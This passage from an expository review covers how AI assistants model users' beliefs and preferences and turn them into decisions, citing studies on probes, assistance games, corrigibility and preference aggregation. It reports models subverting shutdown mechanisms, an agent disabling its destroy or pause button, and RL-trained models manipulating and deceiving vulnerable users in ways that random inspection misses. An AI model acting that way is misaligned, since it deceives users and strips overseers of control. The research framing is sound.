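A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the beliefs. They averaged the model's internal activity over 500 conversations that strongly suggested a particular preference, such as one for low prices, and blended this average into the model's activity during other conversations. If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should change only when the new preference favours a different flight.

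The model trained on Bayesian guesses responded correctly 77 per cent of the time, with both kinds of case weighted equally. The other model stayed close to chance. Inserting random numbers of the same size had almost no effect, so the effect came from the content of the inserted belief.

This is only partial evidence that beliefs drive the recommendations. Editing a single word position in a single layer had no effect, and the researchers had to alter 33 positions across eight layers to change the recommendation. In the later layers, probes could still read the belief, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation.

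To test the last requirement, the researchers calculated the best flight from the beliefs that the probes had found. This raised the Bayesian-trained model's accuracy only from 0.84 to 0.86, so the model was already using its beliefs about as well as it could. The other model's accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.78, so it contained information about the user that it did not fully use, like many of the models that did better at inferring beliefs than at acting on them.

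The Bayesian-trained model does fairly well on Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion and partly satisfies their use criterion. The experiment does not show whether the model meets their uniformity criterion, because it covered only preferences about flights.

### How much evidence a belief is worth

Two assistants can give the same answer about Ana but respond differently to what she does next. Suppose one has seen her take the fast train on one of two trips, and the other on 20 of 40. If both began with no idea of her habits, both put the probability that she takes it next time at 0.5. After one more trip on the fast train, the first should raise this to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

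*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a belief's content as its current prediction and its weight as the number of new observations it is worth. For an ideal reasoner, a belief based on 64 observations has a weight of 64, whether the reasoner saw all 64 in order or only read the totals.

The researchers tested this with coin tosses in nine open models, the largest with 397 billion parameters. When a model was given the full sequence of 64 tosses, its belief carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new observations. When it was given only the totals, the weight ranged from 9 to 151. Larger models came no closer than smaller ones to 64, the actual number of tosses. But when models first reasoned in writing and recorded the counts, the weight was between 58 and 67, whether they were given the sequence or the totals.

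Li and colleagues conclude that these models store an answer but not the evidence for it, and recalculate how much weight to give it from the text each time. In two small models, the researchers used steering, which adds numbers to a model's internal activity, to produce the same prediction as a long record of tosses. Sixteen new tosses removed the change, but a neutral passage about a library did not. In a third model, which had a different design, the change persisted.

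Coin tosses are far simpler than people, but the result suggests that an assistant's memory should record how many observations a belief about a user is based on. The note "Ana takes the fast train about half the time" leaves out how many trips she has made, and the model has no other way to recover that number. The result is also a reason for caution about experiments that insert beliefs about a user, because a belief that changes the next answer may not last through the user's next few messages.

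### Belief self-distillation, step by step

Researchers usually supply facts about a user and look for traces of them inside the model. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with what the model infers about the user, whether right or wrong. The method compresses these inferences into a list of 128 numbers that researchers can read and alter.

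The researchers first show a language model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as gender, income, education and trust in AI. The model's probabilities for the options are its stated beliefs. For example, it might give a 0.6 probability that the user has a middle income. The researchers vary the wording and rotate the order of the options, then average the results, because models can favour an answer simply for being option A.

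They then use two copies of the same model. The first copy reads the conversation but not the questions. The researchers take its internal activity at the last word, in one layer, which is a list of 4,096 numbers called h. They multiply it by a grid of learned numbers, A, to get the 128-number user vector:

v = A × h

The second copy reads a question about the user but never sees the conversation. The researchers multiply v by another learned grid, B, and add the result to the second copy's own activity:

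new activity = old activity + B × v

Training adjusts only A and B, not either copy of the model. It continues until the second copy gives nearly the same probabilities as the model that could see both the conversation and the question. The second copy gets information about the user only through the 128 numbers. The name includes "self-distillation" because the model's own answers serve as the training material.

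The researchers read the user vector by training simple probes on it. In all three models they tested, these probes recovered the model's beliefs nearly as well as probes with access to all 4,096 numbers. To change a belief about income, for example, they take the average vector for users the model considers low-income and subtract the average for users it considers middle-income. Adding the difference through B should make the model treat a user as having a lower income. In one illustration, the model then recommends cheaper holidays.

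In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed 78 per cent of the model's answers about the targeted attribute. Ordinary steering, which calculates the same kind of difference from the full internal activity, changed 21 per cent, and a random change of the same size altered 13 per cent. The advantage over ordinary steering was smaller in the other two models, at 23 percentage points in OLMo 3 7B and 13 in Qwen3 8B. Qwen's answers were also easy to disturb, with random changes altering 27 per cent of them.

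Editing one attribute in Llama also changed 37 per cent of its answers about the other 12. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a model that revises its estimate of someone's income should perhaps slightly revise its estimate of their education. But the figure does not separate sensible revisions from interference. A developer who corrected the assistant's estimate of Ana's income could unknowingly change its assumptions about her politics.

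Most of these tests used the same kind of multiple-choice question as the training, so they are stronger evidence that the vector controls what the model says about a user than that it controls how the model treats the user. Evidence about treatment includes examples in which rewriting the belief changed a film recommendation or a story's main character. Holmov and colleagues also found that a model's belief about a user's intentions affects whether it refuses a request.

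The method cannot show whether a belief is correct, because its labels are the model's answers and not facts about the users. It also finds only the attributes that researchers thought to ask about.

### Why a probe can fail in ordinary conversation

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues designed a dashboard to make conversational AI more transparent and give users more control over it. If Ana saw on such a dashboard that the assistant had classified her as a low-income student, she would understand why it kept suggesting hostels and could change the entry.

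Such a display is only as reliable as its probes, and researchers have often trained these on artificial conversations. Holmov and colleagues tested the effect of this by building 15,000 examples in which a user greets the model, states an attribute and then makes an unrelated request. In Llama, probes trained on these examples scored 0.99 on similar ones, where 1 is perfect, but 0.43 on the model's beliefs about users in more natural text. Probes trained on the natural text scored 0.70 on natural text and 0.72 on the artificial examples.

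A likely explanation is that the probes learned to detect explicit statements in the artificial examples. If a user writes "I have a low income", a probe can succeed by detecting that sentence. In an ordinary conversation, the model might have to infer the user's low income from a question about late rent, which may produce different internal activity.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes trained on natural text, because the model's multiple-choice answers supplied both their training labels and the test labels. Also, more than half of the "natural" collection was adversarial prompts from a safety dataset, and the rest was real chat. Still, a fall from 0.99 to 0.43 is large enough to cast doubt on any dashboard whose developers have tested it only on declared attributes. The stereotyping that Neplenbroek and colleagues measured in templated conversations may therefore also be stronger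 or weaker in real ones.

The vectors for different users were mostly alike. Holmov and colleagues examined what the vectors had in common and found a default user who was male, European, middle-income and apolitical, although the models assigned low confidence to most of these traits. The researchers think the default reflects the conversations they used. For a new user like Ana, it works as a population prior that nobody chose, and a dashboard could at least show it.

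### Whose belief it is

"The assistant believes Ana is in a hurry" sounds as if it refers to one thing, but a language model may be having thousands of conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several candidates for the holder of a belief:

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network behind every conversation | It behaves very differently from one conversation to another |
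| Hardware | A particular machine running the model | One conversation may use several machines, and one machine may serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | The provider may switch to a different model partway through |
| Thread | The whole conversation, even if the model changes | It may join together quite different models |
| Persona | The character the model adopts | A prompt can change it abruptly |

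In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours the thread as the holder of beliefs, which he calls "quasi-beliefs" to avoid assuming that there is a mind behind them. Keeling and Street (2026) attribute mental states to the character in the conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that there is a lasting holder of beliefs. He argues that little connects one step of a conversation to the next except the transcript and the model's fixed weights, so the impression of a continuing partner is an illusion.

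Beckmann and Butlin reply that the steps are connected by much more than a transcript. As a model reads each word, it stores lists of numbers that later steps can use. By the 101st word fragment, each prediction by Llama 3 70B can draw on 64,000 such connections to earlier fragments. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance to the thread, and consider two versions of the persona view strong alternatives. However, a server can delete all these stored numbers and recompute them from the transcript, so it is debatable whether the numbers add anything to the continuity that Birch already accepts.

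An assistant can carry what Ana says in one conversation into others only through stored memory, but in all of them it draws on the same training, including the assumptions it learned about what commuters usually want.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much instances of one model can differ. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. But answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers given after another. The instances seem to share something like a prior but reach different posteriors, even from the same evidence. A developer who checks what an assistant believes about Ana therefore needs to check more than one conversation.

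### Whether a model believes the part it plays

The persona is a further problem, because a model can say things in character that it otherwise treats as false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had models play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and tested statements that the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves".

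The researchers used probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones, and set the scale so that ordinary falsehoods averaged 0 and ordinary truths 1. Prompting a model to play a character, giving it biographical examples or training it on answers in character had little effect on these readings. They compared this with more extensive character training, and with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

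| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the falsehood when challenged | Reasoned from it in a later question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More extensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Simple role-play therefore changes a model's statements much more than what it represents as true. When challenged, the model often withdrew the claim but stayed in character. Deeper training can change both, so we can't always assume that the model is only playing a part. The last row uses a different set of false statements, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

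Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly detect how plausible a statement is. The historical falsehoods scored 0.43 after training on in-character answers, only 0.05 higher than before. The behavioural tests make the conclusion more convincing, because models more often defended statements with higher probe scores.

If Ana asks her assistant to play a stern accountant, it may tell her that she wastes money on fast trains. These results suggest that the remark need not reflect what the model represents as true outside the role. But the experiment tested facts about the world, not beliefs about a user. A model forms those beliefs during the conversation, with nothing from training to keep them stable. To find out whether the accountant's opinion of Ana affects her next booking, a developer would have to compare bookings made with and without the role.

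## Turning beliefs about several people into a decision

A developer who has found out what an assistant believes about Ana still has to decide how those beliefs should guide the assistant's actions. If the assistant affects only Ana, it can work towards her goals while it learns what they are. If it also affects Ben or her sister, it has to weigh one person's losses against another's, and even perfectly accurate models of what each person wants don't determine how to do that.

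### A shared goal that only one player knows

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal that the reward depends on. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) write the reward as R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the assistant's action, and θ is the person's goal. The assistant cannot observe θ, so it chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward given its belief about θ.

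Because the reward depends on θ itself, the assistant gains by learning θ, not by merely appearing helpful. It therefore has a reason to watch the person and to ask any question whose answer is worth the interruption. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system can earn a high rating by fooling the person who rates it. A system that aims for one highly rated reply also has little reason to ask what the person meant.

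In an assistance game, the assistant also does better by accepting correction. Suppose it is considering a non-refundable rail pass for Ana. The pass is worth 10 to her if she will travel often this year and −10 if she won't, and the assistant believes there is a 0.7 probability that she will. Buying the pass without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant proposes the pass and Ana always decides correctly, she will accept only if she will travel often, so proposing it is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

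### Helping to build a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier games. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, where players place and break blocks, and an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal and loses a point for each incorrect one.

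The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. They also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that this assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. A neural network takes the history of play and gives a probability for each type of block at every position, which amounts to a belief about the plan. It also predicts the person's next action, suggests promising moves for the assistant and estimates how well the rest of the game will go. A tree search then simulates sequences of moves, using the predicted human actions to work out what would happen next and the belief about the plan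 to score the result.

A simulated player working alone placed or broke about 200 blocks and finished 71 per cent of the house. With AssistanceZero, the player took 158 actions and the pair finished 80 per cent, with the assistant building 27 per cent of the house. With the best PPO assistant, the player took 191 actions.

The results also depended on which of eight models of the human player Laidlaw and colleagues used in training. The two models that simply maximised reward, one of them an approximation of the noisy-choice rule, built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Assistants trained with these two performed worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of recorded players, although the recordings came from only five people.

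In the final test, 16 people each built a house alone and with three different helpers. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero responded well to correction, so if it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

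Every player could see the plan on the screen, so θ was exact and never changed. The study is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully even when it is very uncertain about the goal. But Ana has no such plan for a pleasant evening, and she may not know what she wants until she sees the options.

### When the assistant stops deferring

The rail-pass calculation changes if Ana makes mistakes and the assistant becomes more confident:

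| | Assistant's belief is 0.7 | Assistant's belief is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the pass now | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Propose it, if Ana never decides wrongly | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| Propose it, if Ana decides wrongly one time in five | 5.0 | 7.5 |

If the assistant's belief is p and Ana's error rate is ε, buying the pass is worth 10 × (2p − 1) and proposing it is worth 10 × (p − ε). Proposing is better only while 1 − p is greater than ε, so the assistant lets Ana decide only while it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than she is.

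That is sensible if the assistant's confidence is justified, but the calculation is the same if it isn't. The assistant that did not know about the false rumour about the fast line put the odds that Ana wanted to save money at 22,000 to one. By this reasoning, it would overrule her even if she made only one mistake in a thousand decisions.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a version of this problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. They prove that an assistant will always leave a fully rational person in charge. If the person makes mistakes, the assistant will leave them in charge only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about their preferences. A system that outputs a single best guess does not meet this condition, even if the guess is accurate.

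Benavoli and colleagues also show that the way a developer asks questions can make a person look irrational. Someone forced to choose between two options they cannot rank may choose differently the next time, and an assistant that treats the reversal as a mistake will then trust that person less. Developers can avoid this problem by allowing the answer "I can't compare these."

Representing uncertainty doesn't help if the assistant misreads the correction. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build either a square or a tower. Two blocks are already stacked. The square needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tower needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the square, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2.

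The robot assumes that the person acts as if building alone. Someone who wanted the square would certainly put the next block at the side, and someone who wanted the tower would do so half the time. After the person puts a block at the side, the probability that they want the square is therefore 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33. The robot still expects a tower and puts the last block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the tower and adds a block at the side. Either way they end up with a tower. The same happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape.

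The robot can solve this by treating the person's move as a deliberate signal. Suppose the person expects a robot that reasons as above but sometimes makes mistakes, with a β of 1. Someone who wanted the tower would expect a reward of 1.76 from putting a block on top and 1.32 from putting it at the side, so a perfectly rational person would put it on top. If the robot knows the person is perfectly rational, a block at the side makes it certain that they want the square, whatever it believed before.

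Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in games where each goal has its own signal and the person can send it without losing anything. Many everyday requests don't meet those conditions. People may also put a block down without meaning to signal anything. Other researchers have criticised this kind of reasoning for relying on an accurate model of the person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least becomes more responsive to what the person does. But a robot that becomes certain after one move can't recover if that move was a slip.

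A more direct approach is to give an instruction to stop strict priority. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that the agent first compare its options by whether they obey the instruction, and consider other benefits only to break ties, so that no benefit can justify disobeying it. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which developers intend to override other instructions.

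Strict priority is part of the agent's goals, so a false belief about Ana cannot weaken it. An assistant with this rule would also obey her when she pressed "stop" by mistake, which is usually a minor drawback. However, the rule protects her only if she notices a problem in time to press the button.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistance game with one user gives no weight to anyone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how this affects a bystander. In a small grid, a user and a bystander each pursue their own goals while an assistant moves boxes to help the user. The researchers measured how much the bystander's actions affected the state of the grid three steps later, and compared this with the same measure when the assistant acted at random.

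The researchers gave the assistant four sets of abilities and tested each in 100 random layouts. When the assistant inferred the user's goal and could only move boxes, it reduced the bystander's influence in 49 to 61 per cent of layouts. When it could also freeze the bystander for three steps, it did so in 96 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed to enter that corner.

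A better model of the bystander would not by itself have changed these results, because the assistant had no reason to use it. The assistant also needs a rule for how much the bystander's interests count.

### Frank, Harold and three ways to share a location

Ajmeri and colleagues provide such a rule in Elessar. When Frank is in Times Square with his privacy-minded uncle Harold, the Gimli app can share Frank's location with everyone, with common friends or only with his mother, Grace.

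The rule scores how well each option serves each person's values, then calculates a shortfall from the best available score:

shortfall = weight × (best score − this option's score) / (best score − worst score)

Frank's security, for example, has a weight of 1. It scores 1 if the app shares with common friends, 0.5 if it shares with everyone and 0 if it tells only Grace. Sharing with everyone therefore has a shortfall of 1 × (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0) = 0.5. The table gives the shortfalls for all the values that differ between options:

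| | Everyone | Common friends | Grace only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's pleasure (weight 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Frank's recognition (weight 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Frank's security (weight 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harold's privacy (weight 4) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total shortfall, S | 4.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Worst single shortfall, R | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Weighted mix, Q | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The total alone would favour sharing with everyone, which leaves Harold with almost all of the loss. The worst single shortfall favours telling only Grace. Elessar rescales S and R so that each runs from 0 for the best option to 1 for the worst, and then mixes them:

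Q = k × (rescaled S) + (1 − k) × (rescaled R)

With k = 0.5, telling only Grace gives 0.5 × (5 − 4.5) / (6 − 4.5) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.17, the lowest Q. k sets how much the total counts compared with the worst shortfall. If k were above 0.75, the rule would share with everyone.

To test the rule, Ajmeri and colleagues asked 58 university students which sharing policy they would choose in various places and company. They used the answers to create 580 simulated users, who moved between eight places, such as a library, an airport and a drug rehabilitation centre. The researchers compared Elessar with three other ways of choosing a policy:

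| How the app chooses | Average experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar's rule | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Primary user's preferences only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive policy | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Most common preference | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

"Worst experience" is the lowest score any user receives in an interaction, averaged across interactions. Fairness is higher when the gap between the best-off and worst-off users is smaller. Elessar did best on all three measures. The most restrictive policy did worst because it did not serve anyone who wanted to be found. But in a society where most users cared little about privacy, following the most common preference gave a very slightly higher average score than Elessar, though a lower score for worst experience.

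The simulated apps worked from known preferences, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an agent's beliefs about people are wrong. The researchers also set the scores themselves, based on the students' choices, and nobody reported how it felt to have an app share their location.

### What it takes to compare people

Elessar's rule assumes that a shortfall of 2 is equally bad for Frank and Harold. Observing their choices cannot confirm this, because strong preferences and careful choosing can produce the same choices. Ajmeri and colleagues ask users to rate their values on a fixed scale, which treats the same rating as equivalent across users and gives Harold a reason to exaggerate.

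The choice in Times Square also depends on whether the scores are rescaled. Adding up the weighted scores without rescaling them gives 6.5 for sharing with everyone, 5.0 for common friends and 8.0 for Grace only. This sum favours sharing with Grace only, while the total shortfall favours sharing with everyone. The two methods disagree because Harold's privacy scores run from 0 to 1.5 and Frank's scores never exceed 1. Rescaling removes that difference in range.

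R is the largest shortfall on any single value, although Ajmeri and colleagues describe it as the worst individual regret. If the app tells only Grace, Frank loses 2, 2 and 1 on three different values, a total of 5. Harold loses at most 4 under any option, so a rule that minimised the worst-off person's total shortfall would reject telling only Grace. In this example, Elessar protects Harold partly because his loss falls on one value while Frank's is spread over three. The simulation's worst scores are calculated for whole people, so the rule's good results there don't come only from how it defines regret.

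Harold's weight of 4 is a belief about Harold, and it might be wrong. With everything else unchanged, telling only Grace is the best choice if the weight is above 3. Between 2 and 3, telling only Grace and sharing with everyone tie, and below 2 the app should share with everyone. If the app believes the weight could be either 4 or 1, it has a good reason to ask Harold before posting anything.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's preferences is never a neutral technical step, because somebody has to decide who counts, how to measure their preferences and which procedure to use. Grace, for example, has no row in the Times Square table. Baum and Slavkovik also distinguish evaluating options from deciding which are permissible. Elessar has no separate step for ruling an option out, so Harold's prohibition only lowers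 the score for sharing with everyone, and enough pleasure for Frank could outweigh it.

Liao and colleagues' Jiminy advisor resolves conflicts by argument and would treat Harold's prohibition as a rule. Telling only Grace keeps Frank's commitment and respects the prohibition, so the advisor would find no conflict and need no numbers. The numbers become useful if Harold has forbidden Frank to tell anyone at all. The advisor could still settle that conflict, but it could not account for Harold being mildly annoyed and Grace being frantic. Ajmeri and colleagues add that a decision everyone accepts may still be unfair to one of them.

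### When the assistant can change what people want

Assistance games and Elessar both treat preferences as fixed while the agent acts. But an agent can satisfy people either by giving them what they want or by leading them to want something easier to provide. An agent with a good model of how preferences change is better able to influence them in this second way.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new preferences, so three exposures total 100. A system that scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll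 and colleagues argue that recommender systems implicitly score this way when they learn to maximise clicks over time.

Another option is to score every step by Bob's initial preferences. The system then leaves him alone, as he would wish. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses it, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories forever. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences at the start might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

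Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count over time, and find problems with all of them. Some reward the system for influencing people in ways they would not want. Others are so cautious that in many situations the best action is to do nothing. Making the system plan less far ahead helps in some cases but can create other incentives to influence people.

Mathematics alone also cannot identify bad influence. If we replace the conspiracy theories with something Bob would be glad to have discovered, the same influence can seem desirable, even though none of the numbers change. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a general theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change.

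Training can produce this kind of influence without anybody designing it. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with the rest.

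Targeting makes manipulation hard to detect. An inspector who checks conversations with 20 randomly chosen users has a 67 per cent chance (0.98²⁰) of including none of the vulnerable 2 per cent. An accurate user model can also do harm, because the system has to identify vulnerable users in order to target them. More recently, the counselling system PUMA moved most of its simulated clients to the stage its designers had chosen. Both studies used simulated people, so they are better evidence of what systems can learn to do than of how often it would work on real users.

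### Giving people options instead of guessing their goals

An agent might avoid some of these problems by not estimating anybody's preferences. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an agent that tries to increase people's power to reach whatever goals they have. The agent considers a wide range of possible goals but forms no belief about which one a person holds. It still needs a model of how people would behave if they had each goal, including how often they make mistakes and what they expect of one another.

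For one person, the measure of power is:

power = log₂ Σ (probability of reaching the goal if the person pursued it)²

The sum covers every possible goal. Suppose a flexible ticket lets Ana catch whichever train she chooses. She can be sure of reaching either of two goals, so her power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A ticket valid only on the slow train gives her log₂(1) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability. Four goals with a 0.5 chance each also give 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² = 1.

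An agent of this kind would buy the flexible ticket without estimating whether Ana prefers speed or saving money. If she always takes the slow train and the flexible ticket costs more, an assistant that had learned her preferences would serve her better.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. The robot did not know the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the method can produce helpful behaviour, but the test involved only one person and a very simple world.

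*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar measure from explicit axioms and concludes that the agent should sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay makes success worth 1 per cent less. If the agent obeys the first command, the person's chance of getting what they want, adjusted for delay, is 0.891. One confirmation raises this to 0.964, and a second lowers it to 0.958. The paper also concludes that the agent should limit the number of options it offers, because people with too many are more likely to choose badly.

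When there are several people, the measure protects those with the fewest options. In one version, the agent divides 1 by the number of goals each person can be sure of reaching, and tries to minimise the sum of the results. If Frank and Harold have two goals each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Taking one away from Harold raises his term to 1, so the total will exceed 1 however many goals Frank gains.

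That protection matters because increasing only the user's power can harm others. In Yang and colleagues' grid, an assistant that maximised the user's influence reduced the bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities. The researchers then had an assistant maximise the sum of both people's influence. In the 106 layouts where helping only the user had harmed the bystander, this increased the bystander's influence in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals.

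An agent following the human-power proposal might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them to coordinate. It might gain more power than they do, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase total human power. This reasoning depends on their measure of human power being right, and they expect the measure to miss some important aspects of power. They therefore have the agent favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one.

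The agent may prevent people from switching it off, which is harder to accept. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, it usually disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end the help it gives. It usually leaves the pause button working, but may disable that too if it expects people to press it often or believes that its help is very valuable. An agent that overestimated its usefulness would therefore be more likely to prevent people from stopping it.
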